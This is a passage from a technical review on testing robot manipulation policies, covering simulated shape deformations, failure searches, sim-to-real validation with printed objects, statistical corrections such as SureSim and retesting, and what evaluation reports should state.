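*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by whether they affect the image, the instruction or the movements the task requires. The table uses two of these distinctions.

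| Change | Changes the image? | Changes the required movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, colour of the table or object | Yes | No |
| Distractors that are not in the way | Yes | No |
| Clutter that is in the way, table height | Yes | Yes |
| Size or shape of the object | Yes | Yes |
| Mass or friction of the object | No | Yes |

Image edits cause the fewest problems for the factors in the first two rows. If a blue table doesn't change how the robot should move, an edited picture contains nearly everything the test needs. Even so, Majumdar and colleagues note that their lighting edits don't move shadows as a real lamp would. But when they ran their anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed scenes, its average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than with edited ones. The comparison is noisy because there were only about 20 real photographs per condition, but it suggests that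 the edits were not the main source of error.

Surface texture usually belongs in the first row, unless it also changes friction, as a rough glaze on a mug would. Clutter belongs in the second or third row, depending on whether the arm has to go around it. An image edit can't represent anything in the last row.

Contact is less of a problem in self-driving, because a car is supposed to avoid touching other objects. Waymo (2026) uses a world model in which engineers can change the weather or create a whole scene with a written prompt. Its examples include an elephant, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, a costume that most lists of clothing would leave out. A pedestrian's shape still affects LiDAR measurements, so the model generates LiDAR data as well as camera images. Waymo's announcement shows that the model can generate such scenes, but doesn't compare the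 car's behaviour in them with its behaviour on real roads.

### Searching through described changes

The tests so far use changes a person chose in advance. Sagar and colleagues search for harmful changes automatically, using the encoder they trained on labelled successes and failures. The encoder turns an image and a sentence, such as an instruction to make a can red, into a code of 512 numbers. Ideally, the code for each change would resemble only the codes for other examples of the same change. Adding the sentences reduced the measured deviation from this ideal from 0.62 to 0.18.

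The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to propose codes that earn a high reward. The reward is positive if the labelled rollout nearest to the proposed code is a failure, and negative if it is a success. The reward for a failure is smaller if the code is far from all the labelled codes or repeats the previous proposal.

The method can assess changes that were not in its training data, but only if the tester thinks of them. Given an image and a description of a new change, the encoder produces a code that places the change among the known ones, and the program estimates how likely it is to cause failure. The method ranked a piece of bread this way, though bread was not in the training data. It could not have generated the bread example, because no part of the system turns a code back into a scene. Sagar and colleagues also acknowledge that some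 codes don't correspond to any physically possible scene.

They tested whether the codes change continuously by gradually dimming a red light over five recordings. The codes moved steadily away from the first recording's code as the policy went from failing to succeeding. That is a good sign for lighting, which a single number already describes. A similar test for geometry would narrow a mug's handle in small steps.

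*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 numbers in a physics simulator and uses words only to limit the search. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search moves the two far apart, a program moves them back together with the smallest possible change. The search also sorts failures by the policy's embedding at the start of the rollout, so that it collects different kinds of failure instead of many copies of one. Because the simulator computes contact, the method avoids the main weakness of generated video. But the 25 numbers describe the objects' positions, the camera, the light and the colours, not the objects' shapes.

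## Would the failures found in simulation happen with real objects?

A simulated failure matters to a manufacturer only if a robot could encounter the object and would then fail with it. No robot will ever encounter a mug with a lump of clay floating beside its handle, so failing with one doesn't matter. A robot could also fail with an ordinary mug in simulation but succeed with the real one, if the simulator makes the opening of the handle 2 mm narrower than it really is.

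### Could the robot meet this object?

Calling a generated shape plausible can mean any of four things:

- Its mesh is valid, with a closed surface that doesn't pass through itself.
- Somebody could make the object from a real material.
- People would still recognise it as a mug, a plug or whatever it started as.
- The robot has a reasonable chance of meeting it in use.

A simulated mug can have a valid mesh but walls too thin for any potter to make, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Other shapes can be made but aren't mugs, like a solid clay cylinder, or are mugs that few robots will encounter, like one shaped like a cat's head. The table shows how well four common safeguards ensure that an object can be made, belongs to the intended category and is likely to be encountered.

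| Safeguard | Valid mesh | Can be made | Recognisable | Likely to be met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement budget | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Usually | No |
| Bounds on latent codes | Usually | Not guaranteed | Usually | No |
| Human ratings | No | No | Yes | No |
| Collected examples | After repairing the scan | Yes | Yes | Only if the sample is representative |

A displacement budget limits how far the handle points move, but it doesn't limit how the rest of the mesh deforms. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, the researchers could not prepare several CrashShapes for a 3D printer because the meshes had open holes or surfaces that were too thin.

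Bounds on latent codes keep a shape close to real examples, but *ADV3D* still produced cars with oblong wheels under such bounds. Ren and Majumdar describe DRAGEN's objects as more realistic than random combinations of simple shapes, but this is their own judgement, not a rating by independent observers. Ratings like those Gao collected for generated digits can establish whether a picture looks like a mug, but not how thick the mug's walls are or how many people own a mug like it.

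For mass-produced parts, manufacturing tolerances would give a range that is easier to defend than a budget the tester picks. If a factory rejects every plug that is more than 0.2 mm too wide, its robot should be able to insert one that is 0.1 mm too wide but will never have to insert one that is 0.5 mm too wide.

In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) train robots on randomly generated parts, with gaps of 1.0 to 1.5 mm on each side between a peg and its hole, and 0.05 to 0.2 mm between the threads of a nut and bolt. These are training ranges, not measurements of factory-made parts, but a tester could replace them with such measurements.

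Wear widens the range over time, and it affects the robot as well as the object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a durability test in which the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps. Scanning plugs after a few thousand insertions would give similar data for objects. Damage is harder to describe with a range because a chip can appear anywhere on a mug's rim. A collection of chipped mugs is probably the best substitute.

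### The printed CrashShapes

Goel and colleagues printed four CrashShapes in plastic (two plugs, a mustard bottle and a screwdriver) and tested them on real robot arms, varying the starting pose from trial to trial. The table gives their results with 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Object | Policy | Successes | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
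| Original plug | Original | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
| Plug CS-1 | Original | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 12–38% |
| Plug CS-1 | Fine-tuned on CS-1 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
| Plug CS-2 | Original | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40–69% |
| Plug CS-2 | Fine-tuned on CS-2 | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 68–91% |
| Original mustard bottle | Original | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Deformed mustard bottle | Original | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
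| Original screwdriver | Original | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Deformed screwdriver | Original | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18–57% |

With the original policies, the interval for each deformed object lies entirely below the interval for the undeformed object, so the drops are very unlikely to be due to chance. The plug results agree well with the simulator, which predicted 25 percent for CS-1 and 45 percent for CS-2 before fine-tuning. The clearest discrepancy is CS-2 after fine-tuning, where the simulated rate of 93.8 percent is slightly above the interval for the real rate.

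After fine-tuning, success at inserting the deformed plugs recovered to 80 or 90 percent, so the earlier failures did not happen simply because the plugs were too wide for the socket. There is no such check for the bottle and the screwdriver, which might be hard for any policy to grasp with that gripper.

Fine-tuning on CS-1 reduced the success rate on the original plug by 8.5 points in simulation. On the real arm, successes on that plug went from 36 to 34 out of 40, which is consistent with either a loss of that size or no loss.

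Four shapes are a small sample, however many trials each one gets. If a fraction q of all CrashShapes caused failures in reality, four chosen at random would all do so with probability q⁴, which is 5 percent at q = 0.47. So even if all four cause real failures, this shows only that about half or more of all CrashShapes would, and only if the four were chosen at random.

The experiment also lacks a useful control, a printed object with a random deformation of similar size. Random deformations caused most of the drop in simulation, so they might also cause most of it with real objects.

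Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, show why such controls matter. They compared three printed patches designed to hide a vase from an object detector with a plain white square and with no patch. Averaged over 20 combinations of distance, lighting and position, the designed patches reduced the detection rate by 54, 42 and 14 percentage points. The white square reduced it by 24 points, more than the weakest designed patch did. At the shortest distance under an LED bulb, the detector missed the vase in all 500 frames without a patch but found it in all 500 with the white square.

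### Printing the simulator's approximation

The printed objects only approximated the shapes that the deformation program produced. Before printing, Goel and colleagues used a program called CoACD to replace each mesh with convex pieces, as they had for the simulator. This made the prints match the simulated objects and removed the holes and thin surfaces that had prevented printing.

The trials therefore test the simulator's physics well but don't test the approximation, because the real objects have the same shape errors as the simulated ones. A plug moulded to the original mesh might behave differently.

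These errors can be larger than the shape changes a tester wants to study. *RoboPSer* (2026) measures them on a simulated robot hand. The approximation is off by at most 0.67 mm on the soft fingertips, but by up to 7.66 mm on one set of finger links.

Bronars and colleagues show that much smaller errors can change the result. They drop a 16 mm peg from a centred position above a hole that leaves a 0.1 mm gap on each side. The peg falls through when the convex pieces are built exactly around the hole, but not when CoACD generates them with its default settings, because those pieces stick out into the hole. Finer settings reduce this error but never remove it.

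Skipping the approximation can be worse. *I2CD* (2026) reports that physics engines silently replace a raw mesh with its convex hull, the shape you would get by stretching a tight skin around the object. A mug's hull has no opening in the handle, so the arm would fail whenever it tried to lift a mug by putting a finger through the handle. *Real-IKEA* (2026) notes that many earlier datasets used crude hulls and that researchers have largely ignored the size of the resulting error.

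### Why contact is hard to simulate

Contact is difficult to simulate even when the object's shape is exact. A finger can push an object but not pull it, and the equations of motion change whenever the two touch or separate. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares how physics engines relax the laws of contact and friction to make them computable.

One result is that objects overlap slightly where they touch. Abuelsamen explains that in many engines, the depth of the overlap under load depends on a chosen stiffness. In some engines, any remaining approach speed v also causes an overlap of about v × Δt, where Δt is the length of a simulation step. At 1 cm per second and a step of 1/120 of a second, this overlap is about 0.08 mm, more than the smallest thread gap in the assembly tasks.

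Holding an object is harder to simulate than walking because it involves many lasting contacts with an object much lighter than the hand. In a benchmark that Abuelsamen cites, the longest time step at which a simulated hand could keep hold of a capsule varied by a factor of 500 between physics engines. In another example from the survey, two-handed grasps succeeded 54 percent of the time in one simulator and half as often in another, though the second test also used lower friction.

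The simulator can also be too pessimistic. One policy in the survey succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. The survey doesn't attribute this gap to contact. A search for this policy's failures in that simulator would have found mostly failures that don't happen on the real arm.

The policy that Bronars and colleagues tested on a real arm gives better evidence about contact and movement, because it has no camera. It finds the hole by touch, using only the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. In simulation, it almost always succeeds with the kinds of peg it trained on, but on the real arm it inserted five such pegs in 73 to 80 percent of attempts. The likely causes of this gap are contact, friction and the way the arm moves, since poor rendering can't affect a policy that uses no images.

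For three other pegs outside the training range, success was 66 percent with a tighter gap, 66 percent with a larger peg and 72 percent with a taller handle. Each peg had about 30 attempts, so the small differences in success from the familiar pegs could be due to chance.

Errors in simulated contact are a particular problem when a search varies shape. A tester who doubts the simulated friction can repeat the test at several friction values. But an error in where two surfaces touch depends on their shape, so it can make one mug seem much harder to manipulate than similar mugs. A search for shapes with low success rates will tend to pick out such mugs, just as it tends to pick out a generative model's mistakes.

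### Training on generated shapes, testing on real ones

Ren and Majumdar avoided this problem by using generated shapes only for training. They tested the resulting policies on 40 common objects with a real Franka Panda arm. The table shows how many objects each policy picked up, with three policies per method.

| Objects added to the training set | Objects picked up, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| DRAGEN's objects | 39, 39, 38 |
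| EGAD's evolved shapes | 37, 36, 36 |
| Random combinations of simple shapes | 36, 36, 36 |
| None | 34, 34, 33 |

DRAGEN's worst policy outperformed the best policy from any other method. If DRAGEN's objects were no better for training than EGAD's, its three policies would take the top three of six places only one time in 20. The advantage is therefore probably real, though it amounts to two or three objects. CrashGen's fine-tuning gains on a real robot also suggest that generated shapes can be useful for training.

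Neither result shows whether a real arm would fail with the generated shapes themselves. One of the failures that did occur involved an ordinary wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper's opening.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, needs n objects that the robot tries both in reality and in simulation, plus N more that it tries only in simulation. If Yᵢ is the real score for object i and fᵢ the simulated one, the estimate of the average real score is

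(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

The first sum covers the n objects with both scores, and the second covers all n + N. The first term, called the rectifier, corrects for the simulator's average error.

Suppose the mug arm succeeds with 70 percent of 60 real mugs, but with only 60 percent of the same mugs in simulation. The rectifier is then +10 points. If simulated success over these and 700 other mugs is 55 percent, adding the rectifier gives an estimate of 65 percent. This is lower than the 70 percent from the real trials because the simulations suggest that the 60 mugs were easier than average.

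The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor, as long as the tester draws all the mugs at random from the same population and picks the 60 at random from those. But a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the differences Y − f have a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ². So when simulations are plentiful, they make the estimate more precise than real tests alone only if ρ is above 0.5.

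To test the method, Badithela and colleagues collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested how well the first policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. The score ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

With 60 real objects and no simulation, the 90 percent confidence interval had an average width of 0.187. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced it to 0.16. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of objects, so reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would take about 60 × (0.187/0.16)², or 82, objects. Simulation therefore reduced the number of real objects needed by about a quarter. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

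The second policy was a version of the general-purpose model π₀ fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20 percent. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted which position was hard, but not which objects were. The first policy's result is more encouraging for tests of geometry. Its scores were averages over the same five positions for every object, so the correlation of 0.72 reflects differences between objects.

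The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The researchers removed object types with no real counterpart, such as plates, but the remaining objects could still be easier or harder on average than the real ones. If the 700 extra objects were 5 points easier in simulation than the population of real objects, the estimate would be about 4.6 points too high, and the rectifier would not correct this. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no collection yet has thousands of real objects with matching 3D models.

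The number of real trials also limits how rare a failure the method can measure. When the researchers drew up to 50,000 simulations from their library, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000, because the uncertainty in the rectifier remained. Even 60 real successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so the method can't verify a failure rate of one in a million estimated by multi-level splitting.

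Later work gets more information from a limited number of real trials. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with real trials so that a tester can stop at any time and the confidence interval remains valid. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose the most informative trials when at most 100 can be run. It varies camera viewpoint, table height and object position, but not object shape.

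SureSim can't be applied directly to the output of a failure search, because CrashShapes aren't a random sample of objects. But a tester could use real trials to estimate what share of CrashShapes cause failures in reality. If a tester printed 30 randomly chosen CrashShapes and 27 made the real arm fail, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would be 74 to 97 percent.

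## How should results be reported and compared?

If 27 of 30 printed CrashShapes make a real arm fail, most of the simulated failures also happen on a real arm. But the manufacturer can't infer from this result how many of its customers' mugs the arm will drop.

| Result | Example | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over a stated distribution | The arm drops 0.8 percent of mugs drawn at random from customers' kitchens | Whether to sell the robot |
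| Worst case found within a stated set | Success falls to 60 percent for one plug within the factory's tolerances | Whether to tighten the tolerances |
| List of failures | The arm drops these twelve mugs | What to investigate or add to the training data |

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of test conditions. In Kim's tests, the same Franka Panda arm with the same scripted controller succeeded in 33.3 percent of rollouts when the conditions covered their whole ranges evenly, and in 63.9 percent when they came from the ranges where it had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. The combined data are useful for training a model that predicts failure, but the combined success rate of 48.6 percent describes only Kim's half-and-half mixture of the two sets of conditions.

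Reporting a worst case doesn't require a distribution over objects, but a search gives only an upper bound on the worst-case success rate. If the search finds a plug on which the policy's true success rate is 60 percent, the policy's worst case within the tolerances is 60 percent or lower. It could be much lower, because the search may have missed the worst plug.

A list of failures can reveal problems that nobody expected, which Corso and colleagues give as a main use of failure search, but it doesn't show how common those problems are. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) therefore recommends looking for the most likely failures instead of any failure. This is hard to do with a collection of mugs that are all assigned the same probability, because every failing mug is then equally likely. The tester would first have to find out how many people own each mug.

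Reports should also explain why each failure happened. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* leaves this to manual analysis. Morrison and colleagues did this analysis for their 49 printed objects. On one long object with sloping sides, the network kept choosing grasps across the object, which failed, though a lengthways grasp on its flat ends would have been stable. They attributed this to the training data, in which nearly all grasps on long objects go across, and suggested improving the data.

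### When a search finds nothing

A result of "no collisions" means little unless the report gives the number of rollouts. Kim's requirements for deploying a policy include zero collisions. A policy that collides in 1 percent of rollouts has about a 50 percent chance of completing Kim's suite of 68 scenarios without a collision if it runs each one once, but almost no chance of completing 1,000 rollouts without one.

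For random draws from a stated distribution, that number is enough to calculate a limit on the failure rate. Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. If N random tests produce no failures, then

Pr[P_fail ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2Np₀²)

where P_fail is the true failure rate and p₀ is the highest acceptable one. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 18,400 tests by this formula. The direct calculation from (1 − p₀)ᴺ needs only 299, so a tester who has seen no failures should use that instead.

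Neither calculation applies to a search that chooses its next test from earlier results. Such a search needs a measure of coverage, or how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible conditions. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Suppose handle openings range from 20 to 30 mm, and the arm succeeds at 20, 22, 26 and 30 mm. No opening is more than 2 mm from a tested one, so the dispersion is 2 mm. This rules out a range of failures wider than 4 mm, but not a jam that occurs only between 24 and 25 mm.

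Dispersion is hard to compute when there are many numbers, so another version averages over a grid of n points with spacing δ:

C = 1 − (1/δ) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/n

Here dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. For the four openings above, coverage is 67 percent with a 2 mm grid but 36 percent with a 1 mm grid. Reports of coverage should therefore include the grid spacing. Coverage also depends on using a measure of distance between shapes that is relevant to the task.

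A search over eight handle points varies 24 numbers. Trying every combination of just three values per number would take 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, shapes. Geometric Red-Teaming tries about 100 per object. That can be enough to find a failure, but many failures could remain even if the search finds none.

Corso and colleagues also describe stopping when new tests add little coverage, but that can happen because the search is stuck near one shape. Evaluators can check the search by running it several times on a policy with a known failure, such as the jam between 24 and 25 mm, and counting how often it finds that failure. If it succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, finding nothing on another policy is at least some evidence that the other policy doesn't have a similar problem.

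### Luck in worst-case scores

Suppose a policy's true success rate is 80 percent on each of 500 shapes, and the tester runs 64 rollouts per shape. The observed rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/64), or 5 points. The lowest of the 500 will typically be about 64 percent. Reporting only this score would suggest that the policy has a weakness, even though shape makes no difference to it.

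This is selection bias, because the tester picks a shape for its low score, and low scores are often partly due to bad luck. It affects the main measure in Geometric Red-Teaming, the "final drop", which is the largest relative fall in success among the shapes the search tried. The table shows the drop that luck alone would produce with 100 shapes and 64 rollouts per shape, as in the grasping test.

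| True success on every shape | Lowest observed success, on average | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 17% |
| 50% | 34% | 31% |
| 25% | 12% | 51% |

The bias is greatest for objects that the policy rarely grasps. The grasping test included any object with an original success rate of at least 25 percent. For an object just above that threshold, luck alone could produce the 50 percent drop that the researchers count as a catastrophic failure.

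The reported average drop of 76.3 percent is larger than any in the table, so the deformations clearly matter. The share of that drop due to luck depends on how many of the 22 objects started with low success rates. Luck matters much less in the other tasks. The plug policy that works from positions starts at 96 percent success and gets 128 rollouts per shape, so luck alone would produce a drop of about 5 percent, while the reported drops are at least 60.9 percent. The drawer scores are averages over 4,096 rollouts, so luck has almost no effect on them.

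The remedy is to retest the chosen shape on fresh rollouts. In the example with 500 shapes, the search takes 32,000 rollouts, and 64 more would bring the expected score back to 80 percent. The new rollouts need new random starting poses. Goel and colleagues fixed the random seed for their simulated environments, so a retest should use a different seed. If the tester retests the ten worst shapes, the report should include all ten new scores, because reporting only the lowest would be selecting again and would give about 72 percent on average.

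Retesting is already common in research on quality-diversity algorithms, which search for a varied collection of good solutions. One such algorithm evolved the EGAD shapes. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) warns that scores recorded during a noisy search can't be trusted, and describes earlier studies that re-evaluate solutions 50 times. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) doesn't use the new scores in the search, and reports the loss from the original results to the corrected ones. The same comparison for CrashShapes would show how much of each drop was due to luck.

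CS-1, one of the printed plugs, already provides a retest of this kind. It seems to be the worst shape from the search with hand-picked handle points, because its simulated score of 25 percent matches a 74 percent drop from 96 percent. Its rate on the real arm was 22.5 percent, so luck probably explains little of that drop.

### Comparing two policies

Shapes found by attacking one policy are an unfair test for comparing it with another. Suppose policies A and B each fail on 10 percent of mugs, and their failures are unrelated. A tester attacks A and collects 20 mugs that A always drops. B handles about 18 of them, so it looks far better, but attacking B instead would have given the opposite result.

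Using a shared, fixed set of objects, such as the 49 EGAD objects, avoids this problem. Morrison and colleagues scale each object so that its smallest dimension is at most 80 percent of the gripper's opening, which is 60 mm for a 75 mm opening and 120 mm for a 150 mm opening. Scaling makes it easier to compare the software that chooses the grasps, but a customer choosing between two robots to buy should test both on objects of the same size.

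A fixed set also needs to be the right difficulty. Kim ran seven vision-language-action models on the 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every time, while the scripted controller always succeeded. One of the models, GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65 percent of rollouts on a set of LIBERO tasks. Because none ever succeeded on Kim's suite, it can't show which model is closest to doing the tasks.

Another option is to attack each policy separately with the same starting objects, displacement budget, number of shapes and number of rollouts. The result can still depend on the attack method, as it does for the two plug policies in Geometric Red-Teaming. With hand-picked handle points, success drops slightly more for the policy that works from positions, but with the vision-language model's points it drops more for the one that uses a point cloud. Running both attacks on both policies and using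 the worse result for each is safer. That gives 74.0 and 77.7 percent, which are too close to rank the policies from one plug.

Relative drops can also mislead. A policy whose success rate falls from 40 to 24 percent has a relative drop of 40 percent, while one that falls from 90 to 45 percent has a relative drop of 50 percent. The first policy has the smaller drop but succeeds less often on both the original and the deformed object.

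Cross-testing means running each policy on the shapes found by attacking the other. The results might look like this:

| Policy | Success on mugs found by attacking A | Success on mugs found by attacking B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 30% |

If the two attacks had equal budgets, the fairest comparison is between A's 75 percent and B's 70 percent. The tester used neither score to choose the mugs, so neither has the selection bias described above. If all four scores were low, the mugs would be hard for both policies, or the simulator might have made them hard, for instance by narrowing their handles.

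### Do failure shapes transfer between policies?

Geometric Red-Teaming doesn't test the shapes it finds for one policy on other policies, so its results don't show whether failures transfer. Probably only some of them do. Any policy that tries to put a finger through a handle will fail if the handle is too narrow. But some policies depend on a detail that others don't use. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), one policy with access to the exact geometry succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of held-out tests by pinching a narrow tab on a pot's handle. Making the tab thinner might cause this policy to fail without affecting one that grips the pot elsewhere.

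*Beyond the Patch* (2026) attacks camera-guided policies with a specially designed 3D object. An object designed against a single wrist camera also worked against a stereo camera setup, but this transfer between cameras doesn't show that the object would also defeat an independently trained policy. The attack adds its features to a given shape, such as a dog or a duck, so it provides little evidence about geometry.

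Kim found four ranges of conditions in which both the Franka Panda and the UR5e succeeded less than 40 percent of the time, even though the arms have different grippers. But the UR5e tests didn't vary object shape, so we can't tell from them whether the shapes that make one arm fail also make the other fail.

### Describing a shape with one number

A report on failure shapes should also state how much they differ from the original shape. Geometric Red-Teaming uses the change in angular-deficit entropy, the complexity measure that EGAD also uses. Page, Koschan and colleagues developed this measure for curves and meshes in *Shape Analysis Algorithm Based on Information Theory*. The entropy in bits is H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b), where p(b) is the share of vertices whose angular deficit (2π minus the sum of the angles that meet there) falls in bin b.

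Page and colleagues illustrate the idea with a square outline marked by 16 evenly spaced points. The outline turns by 90 degrees at the 4 corner points and goes straight at the other 12, so its entropy is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.8 bits. A circle has zero entropy because it turns by the same amount at every point.

The entropy of a mesh depends on where its vertices are. A cube with vertices only at its 8 corners has an entropy of zero, because all the angle deficits are 90 degrees. Dividing each edge in two leaves the shape unchanged but gives 26 vertices and an entropy of 0.89 bits. Dividing each edge in ten gives 602 vertices and 0.10 bits. Page and colleagues therefore assume evenly spaced vertices. This is less of a problem in Geometric Red-Teaming, which compares each deformed mesh with an original that has the same triangles. Scores for different objects may still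 not be comparable.

Bin width matters too. EGAD's bins are about 1.4 degrees wide, roughly 490 times as wide as those of Page and colleagues. On a closed surface with no hole through it, the deficits add up to 720 degrees, so with 10,000 vertices the average is 0.07 degrees. With EGAD's bins, a smooth ball and a smooth egg with that many vertices would both score about zero.

Even with suitable bins, the entropy misses differences that matter to a robot:

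- **Size:** Enlarging a plug by 5 percent leaves every angle and the entropy unchanged, but the plug may no longer fit its socket.
- **Position:** A lump inside a mug's handle adds about as much entropy as the same lump on its base, but only the one in the handle blocks the finger.
- **Repetition:** Page and colleagues' model of a rabbit scored 10.1 bits, while their dragon scored 9.1, because many of the dragon's features, such as its scales, repeat.

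*Towards understanding what makes 3D objects appear simple or complex* (Sukumar, Page and colleagues, 2008) identifies six attributes that affect how complex an object looks to people: surface variation, symmetry, the number of parts, how easily it divides into simpler parts, fine detail and topology. A single complexity score can't show which of these has changed.

The entropy agrees well with people's judgements of complexity, so Goel and colleagues also treat it as a guide to plausibility, which is a different property. A metre-tall mug has the same entropy as an ordinary one of the same design, and a mug shaped like a cat's head may be complex but is a real product. Their complexity figure is also a median over the ten worst shapes, while the drop comes from the single worst, so the shape that caused the drop could be much more distorted than the figure suggests.

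Measurements in millimetres, such as the largest movement of any vertex and the change in the handle opening, are easier to interpret. Goel and colleagues suggest dividing the displacement budget by the object's largest dimension when comparing objects of different sizes. A budget of 3 mm is 3 percent of a 100 mm mug but 10 percent of a 30 mm plug.

### What a report should state

- The distribution or set of objects, how the tester chose them, and which ones the tester excluded.
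- The policy version, the simulator or robot, and the definition of success.
- The number of objects, the number of rollouts per object, and every shape the search tried, including those that caused no failure.
- Success counts for each original and altered object, with an overall margin of error that reflects the number of objects as well as the number of rollouts.
- For a worst case, the results of a retest on fresh rollouts.
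- For a search that found nothing, its coverage and how often it finds a known failure.
- For a comparison, which policy the tester attacked to find the shapes, and the budget for each attack.
- The mesh files, and the size of each change in millimetres.
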